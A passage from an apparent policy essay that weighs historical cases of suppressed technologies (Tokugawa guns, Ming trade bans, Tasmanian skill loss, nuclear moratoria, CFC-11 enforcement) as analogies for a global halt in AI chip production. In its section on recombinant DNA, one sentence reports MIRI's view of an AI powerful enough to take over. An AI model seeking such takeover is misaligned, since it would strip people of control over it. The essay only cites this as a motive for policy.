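Perrin was closer to the truth about technical progress. The matchlock remained Japan's standard gun for more than three centuries, while European armies moved on to flintlocks, which use a spark instead of a burning cord, and later to rifles. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks never came into wide use. Gunsmiths made small improvements, such as lighter barrels. But farmers didn't need a better gun, warriors had no wars in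 which to test one, and the shogunate didn't want the lords better armed.

### Whether the controls caused the decline

Orders for guns could have fallen because the shogunate restricted production or because peace left people with little reason to buy them. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes an argument for the first explanation. On this view, the controls kept the lords from getting guns at home or abroad, so the shogunate had no need to make any for itself.

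The order books of Sakai's Inoue workshop, which survive from 1752 onwards, suggest that demand mattered more. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the city's smiths lived mostly on repairs. One domain sent them 349 guns to mend in four separate years. In 1752 the Inoue workshop had orders for 29 new guns and 153 repairs. By the early 1840s it was selling more than 200 new guns a year, and Sakai's smiths together supplied 239 lords and other warrior houses. Sales grew even though the Tokugawa were still in power and the smiths still had to report their orders. 藪田 attributes the revival to reforms that encouraged military training and to fear of Russia, which was expanding towards Japan from the north.

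The Inoue family's books probably make the recovery look stronger than it was, because the family was unusually successful. Its business grew while Sakai's older gunmaking houses declined (林 2024, *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*). However, the whole city had more than 1,500 orders in the early 1860s. If this is an annual figure, as the size of individual workshops' orders suggests, it is about three times the 1690s level but less than half the 1653 level.

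The controls also failed to keep gunmaking skills from spreading. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai, a rich northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade, then set up his own gun works, which produced weapons until the nineteenth century. The shogunate could order smiths not to teach outsiders, but a forge, unlike a chip fab, was easy to hide inside a large domain.

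Peace therefore explains most of the fall in orders, though the controls probably made it steeper. The controls mattered more in keeping the lords from competing for better weapons. The case only weakly supports the claim that political will alone can stop a technology, because the shogunate was restricting something few people wanted at the time.

### The end of isolation

Japan could keep its old guns as long as foreign armies stayed away. In the 1630s the shogunate expelled the Portuguese and confined the remaining European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. By the early nineteenth century, Russian expansion and the arrival of foreign ships had raised doubts about the country's defences. 梶's *高島流砲術の形成過程における長崎オランダ商館の役割と貢献* describes a new school of gunnery in Nagasaki that imported Dutch weapons and used Dutch military manuals. Japan had therefore begun to modernise its weapons before the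 American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships in July 1853.

Perry's arrival made the problem urgent, and in 1854 Japan signed a treaty with the United States that opened two ports to American ships. In 1858 it agreed to wider trade with several Western countries. The threat at first brought more orders to Sakai's traditional gunsmiths, but their orders collapsed from 1865 as Japanese armies turned to Western guns. Domains that had bought modern weapons of their own defeated the shogunate in 1868.

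Matchlock-making died out after that. The smiths switched to making knives and tools, and 林 writes that nobody practises the craft today and that many details are unknown. Craftsmen do still forge swords by traditional methods. The gunsmiths' skills had survived more than two centuries of Tokugawa rule but disappeared within a few decades because of competition from better guns.

### What made suppression possible

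Both governments restricted technology most successfully where one authority controlled all producers, no nearby rival was using the technology against them, and the rulers lost little income from the restrictions. The Ming ban on private trade failed where these conditions were missing.

| Case | One authority over all producers? | No nearby rival? | Little lost income for the rulers? |
|---|---|---|---|
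| Ming state voyages | Yes, the emperor owned the fleet | Yes, the main threat came by land | Yes, stopping saved money |
| Ming ban on private trade | On paper only | Not once piracy grew | At first, but licences later brought in fees |
| Tokugawa controls on guns | Mostly | Yes, until about 1800 | Yes |
| Worldwide halt in chip production | No, at least two governments would have to agree | No rival outside, but rivals inside | No |

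The Tokugawa could hold a lord's family hostage and take away his land. Nobody has such power over the United States or China.

An incident in 1743 shows how useful a single authority can be. The shogun's senior official in Osaka heard that two Sakai gunsmiths had an order from one lord for 800 new guns, which might have meant the lord was preparing for war. The authorities summoned the smiths and found that the order was to repair 250 old guns. In a chip halt, American officials who heard a similar rumour about a Chinese fab would have to rely on inspectors, and on China to let them in. If they didn't believe the answer, they might reopen their own fabs.

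On the other hand, chip production is much more concentrated than gunmaking was. Sendai could copy Kunitomo's methods with a few trained craftsmen, but a country that wants EUV machines has to buy them from ASML. An agreement among a few governments could therefore give them more control over chip production than the shogunate had over guns.

Lost income is a greater obstacle to halting AI chip production than it was to the Ming and Tokugawa decisions. Giving up the treasure fleet saved the Ming money, and guns were a small trade in Tokugawa Japan, which was at peace. AI chips earn far more, and the governments that would have to stop production want the chips for their own economies and armies.

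Governments could at least afford to copy the shogunate's stipends. *Slowing Moore's Law* lists more than 38,000 employees at TSMC and more than 104,000 at Intel, though both figures are some years old. Paying all of them $100,000 a year would cost about $14 billion, less than half of what TSMC now earns from high-performance computing in a quarter. Stipends would reduce the temptation to work for a secret project and keep the engineers available, so governments could restart production sooner if they changed their minds. But stipends would not help shareholders, or customers who wanted chips.

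A halt could come close to meeting all three conditions only if the major governments came to see AI chips as the Ming court saw its fleet, as more of a burden than a benefit. A severe fear of superintelligence might lead them to that view.

### A halt without an outside competitor

A complete worldwide halt would have one advantage over the Tokugawa controls. Japan's isolation ended because other countries had spent two centuries improving their ships and guns. If every country stopped making AI chips, nobody would be developing better ones, so no foreign power could use them to force the others to catch up.

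Knowing about a better technology was not enough to make Japan adopt it. The Japanese had flintlocks to study for two hundred years but did without them until they felt threatened. People under a chip halt would also know that faster chips were possible, and governments might hold off making them as long as they were confident that nobody else was doing so. A global halt could therefore probably last longer than the Japanese case suggests, at least as far as foreign competition is concerned.

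The advantage disappears if a single capable country stays out of the halt. If that country kept improving its chips at the historical rate of about 30% a year, they would be 14 times as cost-effective after ten years (1.3^10) and 190 times after twenty. It would probably progress more slowly without foreign suppliers and customers, but the gap would still widen every year, and the danger to countries that had stopped would grow.

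Even if every country joined the halt, it would face the same kind of internal pressure that wore down the Ming ban. The court licensed private trade in 1567 because its own subjects had kept trading illegally for profit and suppressing them had become more trouble than it was worth, not because a foreign fleet forced it to. Companies and governments that wanted AI chips would have an even stronger motive to seek an exception, although they would find it far harder than the Ming smugglers did to go ahead without one.

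## Long stagnation and lost skills: Rome, Song China and Tasmania

The Ming emperors and the Tokugawa shoguns deliberately held a technology back. A halt in chip production would be harder to end if it could continue without enforcement, because the economy had stopped growing or people had forgotten how to make chips. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen cites long periods of stagnation, and even regression, as a reason not to assume that chips must keep improving. Rome and Song China are common examples of growth that faded, and Tasmania is a well-known but much disputed example of lost skills.

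### Growth that faded

Many premodern economies had what Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, calls efflorescences, sustained spurts in which population and living standards rose together, cities grew and technology improved. Economic historians used to describe all premodern economies as growing slowly or not at all, which he calls an error. His examples of efflorescences include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China. Rodriguez extends the term to Rome and Song China.

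Between the first century BCE and the first century CE, she writes, Rome's population grew rapidly, its people traded over long distances, and they produced more coal and ate more meat. Nobody kept national accounts, so historians rely on physical traces. Roman smelters released lead when they extracted silver from ore, and the wind carried some of it to Greenland, where scientists can date the layers of ice that contain it. Lead levels were high in the early empire, fell around the time of the plague that began in 165 CE, and stayed low for centuries.

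But lead mainly reflects silver mining, and a state can mine more silver to pay its soldiers without its farmers getting any richer. The number of known shipwrecks, another popular measure, also peaks around the height of the empire, perhaps partly because divers easily spot the clay jars in which Romans shipped wine and oil. Merchants later switched to wooden barrels, which rot.

China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had movable type, blast furnaces, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machinery. Its largest ships had watertight compartments and crews of around 1,000. Farm output grew faster than the population, which may have more than doubled in some regions during the eleventh century.

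In the 1960s, the historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, not far below the output of all Europe in 1700. His figure is the most famous for this period, but he based it partly on tax receipts, which show how much the state collected rather than how much iron the furnaces made. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, has criticised the calculation, though he agrees that the industry grew greatly.

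Even if Hartwell's figure was right, more iron alone would not show that China nearly had an industrial revolution. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, argues that historians have to explain a sustained acceleration in income per person, driven by innovation in energy, materials, transport and much else at once.

The Song lost northern China to invaders in 1127 and the rest to the Mongols in 1279. Britain began to industrialise about six centuries after the first defeat and sixteen centuries after the plague that struck Rome. No authority held industry back throughout those centuries, so stagnation can last a long time without anyone enforcing it. But people in China kept printing books and smelting iron, and Goldstone counts a later efflorescence under the Qing. Growth kept returning without becoming permanent, and most of the technology survived between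 these periods of growth.

### Why neither became an industrial revolution

Rodriguez finds no consensus on why growth stopped in Rome and Song China. She describes three schools of thought, with very different implications for how easily growth restarts.

| What an industrial revolution needs | Why Rome and Song China did not have one | How easily growth restarts |
|---|---|---|
| A growing population that can afford consumer goods | Bad luck | Easily, once markets are large enough |
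| Abundant natural resources as well | Song China may have lacked the resources of an empire, but Rome had them | Only where people can get enough energy and materials |
| Markets, resources, and institutions and a culture that reward innovation | The full combination never came together | Perhaps very rarely |

Some scholars in the last group think the Black Death helped Britain industrialise. The plague killed between 23% and 60% of Europe's people and left survivors with up to twice the resources they had before. Labour became expensive while coal was cheap, which gave employers a reason to invest in machines. If the industrial revolution depended on a plague, convenient coal and a scientific culture, it looks like a lucky accident, though nobody can tell how lucky Britain was because it happened only once.

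The sociologist Joseph Bryant argued that a change as large as the West's move to modernity must have needed long preparation. Goldstone replied that the change was sudden and contingent, and came around 1800. If Bryant is right, survivors of a disaster who kept their institutions would already have done most of the preparation, while survivors who lost them might take centuries to modernize again. If Goldstone is right, the time needed is harder to predict.

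This disagreement matters most after a collapse, where it accounts for much of the spread in Rodriguez's estimates of recovery time. It matters less for a halt in an otherwise healthy world, which would still have customers, energy and research institutes. All three schools would expect such a world to start making chips again unless somebody prevented it or nobody knew how. In a long slump, the first explanation gives less reason to expect a restart, because a poor or divided world might lack the large markets that a leading-edge fab needs.

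### A model of skill loss

People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians had lost many skills because too few people were left to learn from. One site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared.

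In Henrich's model, N learners in each generation all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, because complex skills are hard to copy. Learners' results also vary, by an amount β, so a few of them surpass their teacher through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and the next generation copies that person. In each generation, average skill therefore changes by

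Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which Henrich uses for the learners' results. Average skill stays level when the two terms cancel out, which happens at

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

A skill with α/β = 7 improves if the number of learners is above a critical number of e^6.423, or about 616, and decays if it is below. Each additional point in the ratio multiplies the critical number by about 2.7, so a slightly harder skill, with a ratio of 8, has a critical number of about 1,670.

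Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill when Europeans arrived. He illustrates the effect of isolation by supposing that the number fell from 4,000 to 1,000. If β is 1, a skill with a ratio of 8 gains 0.87 points per generation among 4,000 learners but loses 0.52 among 1,000. A skill with a ratio of 7 improves in both cases, but more slowly among 1,000. In the model, simple skills can therefore improve while complex ones disappear, and Henrich notes that Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

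He also tests the rival explanation that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their cold, maritime climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, had a similar way of life in an even harsher climate, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

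### The case against the model

Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, replied that the islanders' tools were good enough for the tasks they had. He argued that people are more likely to drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or found another technology than because they lack experts to copy. He also distinguished knowledge from motor skill and wanted Henrich's model to include the time it takes to learn. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, answered that his model covers knowledge too. He added that the model assumes everyone can find and copy the best person on the island, which makes losses less likely, so a more realistic assumption would strengthen his conclusion.

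Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disagree. They argue that population size has no consistent effect on skill if people learn only from their parents or copy what most others do, and that people can make up for a shortage of gifted learners by practising more. Their objection to the archaeological evidence is stronger. Bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy canoes, which are all harder to make. Fishing is an uncertain example of a lost skill, since Henrich himself cites a suggestion that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

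*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that Henrich's result may depend on his choice of the Gumbel distribution. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 learners raises the expected best result by about 1.1 standard deviations under that distribution, but by only about 0.4 under an ordinary bell curve, so population size would still matter, but much less. Henrich defends his choice by arguing that the Gumbel distribution arises naturally when people repeatedly pick the highest value from a sample.

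Tests on other societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other influence on technology, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported the model. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues object in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that several of the negative studies counted only the people in one group, although the model concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbours. They add that larger groups did better in laboratory experiments. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes in which participants who could copy one earlier plane improved over the generations, while those who could choose among two or four did not. Too many examples may have overloaded their memory.

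Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a society can lose a complex technology just by becoming smaller. For chips, the idea behind α is more useful than the island's history. A new engineer who learns a delicate process from an expert will usually do it a little worse at first. The industry needs enough practice to make up the difference, and nobody would get any during a complete halt.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

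MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply a similar idea to nuclear weapons, which have an enormous written record. They use the history of the bomb and designers' recollections to argue that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, held by people rather than written down. In their view, if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

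MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the first designers of the atomic bomb had badly underestimated the task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

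A 1960s experiment by the American weapons laboratory at Livermore suggests that documents can preserve more than this argument allows. The laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* reports that they succeeded. But a design on paper is only part of the work, and the engineering that surprised people at Los Alamos came mostly after the physics.

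The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 but kept its laboratories open. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes older scientists training a new generation to maintain weapons they cannot test. Scientists search through filing cabinets for results from the 1950s and 1960s, and even a new glue in an ageing weapon can make designers unsure whether it will still work. The designers have become less confident, but they have not lost the technology.

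The loss was more serious where production had stopped. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the country had lost the knowledge needed to make a secret material for one of its warheads. The material was last made in the 1980s, few records had been kept, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Restarting production caused delays and cost tens of millions of dollars more than planned, but it succeeded. This is probably the closest parallel to restarting a single step in a fab, and it suggests that a process can be lost in about twenty years and still be recovered.

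Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament hard to reverse means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. The chip industry is a similar system, spread over far more companies and countries than nuclear weapons production.

### What chip-making would lose

Nobody has closed the entire chip industry and tried to reopen it years later, so any account of what would happen is inference. The loss of skill would depend heavily on how complete the closure was. If the halt spared phone chips, little skill would be lost, since engineers would stay in practice. If old fabs stayed open but leading-edge ones closed, the industry might lose the ability to run EUV machines but still be able to make 28-nanometre chips. The losses would be greatest if every fab closed and the equipment makers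 went out of business.

Suppose that fab engineers work from age 25 to 65, that their ages are evenly spread, and that nobody new joins after the fabs close. After ten years, three quarters of them would still be of working age, including many with long experience. After thirty years, only a quarter would be. They would all be over 55, and none would have had more than ten years' experience when the fabs closed.

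| | After ten years without production | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Most still of working age, but out of practice | A few who were junior when production stopped |
| Fab machines | Many repairable if someone looked after them | Mostly useful as models to copy |
| Suppliers of parts and chemicals | Some still serving other industries | Specialised ones gone |
| Documents and designs | Largely readable | Incomplete, and perhaps hard to open |
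| Knowledge that it can be done | Intact | Intact |

These entries are guesses, but the order of loss seems fairly safe. Teams would break up first, well before their members retired. An engineer at a fab knows one part of the process and knows which colleague to ask about the next. Getting a high yield depends on the whole group and the particular machines it works with, so reassembling the same people in a different building would restore only some of the skill.

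Documents would preserve much of the physics, the chemistry and the design of the machines. They would help less with the many small adjustments that make a process work, which companies keep secret and engineers may never write down. A clock from Song China shows both the value and the limits of a good description. In the 1090s the official Su Song finished a water-driven astronomical clock tower and left a detailed book about it. The invaders of 1127 took the clock away, and later Chinese attempts to build another reportedly failed. In the twentieth century, more than 800 years after the clock was finished, engineers who had better tools and already had the general skills used the book to build working versions.

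Unlike Su Song's book, most chip documents are computer files, which can be read only with a working computer. Engineers also need computers to run design software and control the chipmaking machines. After thirty years without any new chips, computers would be scarce and old. A society that planned ahead could print the most important records and store spare computers, but companies going bankrupt might not bother.

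Old machines and finished chips would help too. Engineers could take an EUV machine apart and measure its mirrors, even if it no longer ran. But China has not yet matched ASML, even with an active chip industry, plenty of money and access to the published research. Copying would be harder still without working fabs to test the copies in.

The knowledge that a 2-nanometre chip is possible would last as long as anyone remembered having one. That knowledge is valuable because EUV lithography took decades to develop, while many people doubted that it would ever work in a factory. Anyone redeveloping it would know which approach had succeeded, and investors would know that funding it could pay off.

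The industry took about 65 years to get from the first microchips to today's most advanced ones. After a complete closure of ten years, a determined coalition could perhaps produce older kinds of chip within two or three years and the most advanced kinds within five to ten. After a closure of thirty years, getting back to the most advanced chips might take one to two decades. If these guesses are roughly right, lost skills could stretch a ten-year halt to fifteen or twenty years for the best chips, even if nobody enforced it after the first ten. Lost skills would not make the halt permanent, because people would remember what chips could do and would pay high prices for the old ones that still worked.

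Governments could influence how much of this skill was lost. If they wanted to be able to reverse the halt, they might keep one small fab running under inspection to train engineers, much as the American laboratories train weapons scientists. In Henrich's model, replacing 2,000 practitioners of some step with 50 would lower the highest ratio of α to β the group could sustain from about 8.2 to 4.5. Written instructions and precise measurement should reduce α, so engineers would probably do better than the model implies, but they might still lose the most delicate steps. A training fab would also shorten breakout time for its host country, so a government that feared superintelligence more than stagnation would have a reason to close that fab too and let the engineers retire.

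## Modern bans and moratoria: which ended and which lasted

Since the Second World War, governments and scientists have suspended or banned several technologies while experts in them were still working. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett separates some of these cases into moratoria that soon ended and those that led to lasting bans. The first group includes the moratoria on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014. The second includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the restrictions on human cloning. Nearly all his examples stopped a kind of research or a particular use. Limits on producing CFCs and nuclear bomb material, which he leaves out, are closer to a halt in chip production.

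### Moratoria that scientists lifted

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms). These included experiments that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give them genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their safety measures to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982, diabetics could buy insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

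The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments ended quickly because the scientists who feared the experiments also wanted to do them, and because they could start with the safest ones and learn as they went. AI developers also want to continue, but MIRI denies that anyone can safely learn this way about an AI powerful enough to take over. Governments that agreed with MIRI would have no obvious equivalent of the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for resuming their experiments.

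Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In January 2012, bird flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. This affected only about twenty projects and did not bind private or foreign laboratories. The government lifted the measure in December 2017, after setting up a process for reviewing such experiments in advance. But in May 2025, after years of argument over the origin of Covid-19, President Trump ordered a new suspension until officials had written stricter rules. Barnett's two classes are therefore less distinct than they look, since a short moratorium can last longer than planned or be reimposed.

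### Nuclear tests and human cloning

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed before governments agreed on a partial ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all their tests that November. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and growing public alarm about radioactive fallout, the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but no country has done so since.

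The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal because the governments could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. This exception is probably a major reason the ban lasted. The United States carried out about four fifths of its more than 1,000 tests underground, and it developed new warheads that way for another three decades. The nuclear powers that signed gave up a kind of testing that they could replace and that other countries could detect from fallout.

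Human cloning became a practical worry in 1997, when Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Many countries soon banned the cloning of babies. The United States still has no federal ban, though some states do, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. The taboo has still lasted, partly because few people want a clone. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and most infertile couples have safer ways to have a child.

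The related ban on editing the genes that children inherit has been broken once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The ban survived because he had shown others no way to get rich or powerful. Barnett thinks it is unclear whether governments will ever lift these bans, unless the bans become impossible to enforce.

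### Nuclear power

Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium is Barnett's main example of a pause that turned into a ban. In March, days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors offline for three months. In June, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The suspended reactors never restarted, and the last three plants closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis.

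The three-month pause after Fukushima contributed less to Germany's nuclear phase-out than the order of events suggests. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. After Fukushima she returned to a policy that much of the country had supported for a decade. Germany could also replace nuclear power with coal, gas, wind and imported electricity. A three-month pause in chip production would have no comparable popular movement behind it today, so it would be less likely to become permanent in the same way.

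American nuclear capacity has stayed at about 100 gigawatts since 1990, although building a reactor was legal throughout. Rick Korzekwa attributes this mainly to regulation in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and affect society. Drawing on case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, he writes that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. He argues that regulators have good reason to be strict because the public blames them if they approve something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone blames them for refusing something useful.

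Korzekwa also describes how restrictions can reinforce themselves. Nuclear plants once got cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and protests led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged further orders. Chipmakers would face the same problem if a cap or slow approvals kept them from building new fabs.

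But demand and costs unrelated to regulation also mattered. American utilities were cancelling reactor orders years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because electricity use was growing more slowly than they had expected and interest rates were high. Coal, and later cheap gas, could supply the same customers. Existing reactors also ran for more of the year, so nuclear output rose by about 40% between 1990 and 2010 without new capacity. France, which had built reactors quickly in the 1980s, took 17 years to finish its latest one, which suggests that lost practice can raise costs as much as strict rules can. Regulation probably made a bad investment much worse, but the factor of ten seems too large to attribute to regulation alone.

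Several governments and companies have since moved to reverse nuclear shutdowns. Japan had no reactor running for almost two years after September 2013, but it had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed for economic reasons five years earlier. These reversals came when electricity was scarce or expensive. Owners who had kept their plants in good condition could restart them far sooner than they could have built new ones, and the same is true of idle fabs.

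### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the closest case to a worldwide halt in the production of a commercial good. CFCs were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, but they destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped making them for nearly all uses by 1996, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

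Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. Big chemical companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, rich countries paid to convert factories in poorer ones, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The halt has also never been complete. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, point out that the Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. Governments had assumed that hardly any of these chemicals would escape, but according to Chemistry World, Reimann's team found that 4% do, and that their industrial use has grown by 160% since 2000. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by six to eleven years. An exemption for phone chips might grow in a similar way, since it would cover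 much of the equipment that also makes AI chips.

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers use to make foam. Once production stops, CFC-11 should enter the air only from old foam and equipment, and in smaller amounts each year. Scientists can check this by measuring how much is in the air. If M is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔM its change over a year and τ the gas's average lifetime there, then yearly emissions are roughly

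E = ΔM + M/τ.

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so the amount in the air would fall by about 1.7% a year if nobody released any. It fell by 0.85% a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues used a fuller model in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 to 67,000, though reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

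Two other measurements suggested a new source in Asia. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, so the extra gas was probably coming from the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that arrive on winds from eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. Changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Demolishing old buildings would have released CFC-11 first in rich countries, but American emissions were falling. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

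Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the source of the rest.

Investigators in China had meanwhile found companies using CFC-11 to make foam. *Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces and described the practice as widespread. One company's representative said the legal substitute cost about $150 a tonne more, according to McLaughlin (2018).

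China's government then inspected 19 foam makers. It found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and was still investigating the other six, according to a Chinese embassy letter cited in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. It also found two companies making CFCs illegally. HVACR News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that the environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties.

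Emissions fell quickly after that. Science News reported that eastern China released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 less than its yearly average for 2014 to 2017. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found that world emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to their level before the breach. Because the fall came before the pandemic, they think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere was the likely cause. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the Protocol and quoted Montzka as saying the treaty seemed to have passed a major test.

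It passed late, because the first paper came out about five years after emissions rose. By then the producers had made far more CFC-11 than had leaked out. The 2021 paper estimates hidden production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. All developing countries together had reported making less than 50,000 tonnes a year when their legal production peaked in the late 1990s. Inspectors found only a small part of the hidden production, so most of the illegal factories may have shut down without anyone identifying them.

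The money at stake was tiny by the chip industry's standards. If $150 a tonne was a typical saving, the foam makers who used the illegal gas together saved between $4 million and $15 million a year, about the price of 120 to 480 H100s, and their suppliers earned something too. A secret chipmaker would have far more to gain, but it would need a fab that satellites can see, whereas a CFC plant can be small and simple.

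China's government could stop the breach because private companies on its own territory were responsible and the country lost little by closing them. Governments might find it harder to end a breach they had ordered themselves. Even when governments haven't ordered a breach, measuring emissions doesn't always lead to action. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026), a World Meteorological Organization article, reports that known sources of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Protocol also covers, should have released at most 3,700 tonnes in 2023, but measurements imply about 14,200. The gap has persisted for years and nobody has explained it.

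### Material for nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Several states have stopped producing it for weapons without a treaty. The United States made its last plutonium for weapons in 1988 and Russia in 1994. Britain announced in 1995 that it had stopped, and France in 1996. Outside analysts think China stopped around 1990, but it has never formally promised not to resume. India, Pakistan and North Korea are still producing, and Israel may be.

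The states that stopped making fissile material already had more than they needed. When the Cold War ended, the United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads and had hundreds of tonnes of surplus material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a state can stop making fissile material for decades and remain a nuclear power. If AI chips have a half-life of about five years, a state that stopped making them would lose computing capacity every year and have a growing reason to start again.

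The United Nations General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on what the negotiators should discuss. The Conference's 65 members decide by consensus, and for years some of them held up the talks by linking them to other disputes, such as weapons in space. In 2009 the members finally agreed on a programme of work, but Pakistan then prevented them from carrying it out. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well, because India has more material and a ban on new production alone would make that advantage permanent. Pakistan became more determined after 2008, when supplier countries allowed India to buy uranium abroad for its power stations, which leaves more of India's own uranium for bombs.

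A halt in chip production would raise the same objection on a larger scale. If Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five American technology companies together had around 14 million. A halt that let everyone keep their existing chips would leave those companies with about seven times as much compute as all of China, so Beijing would probably demand limits on existing chips too.

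### Non-proliferation

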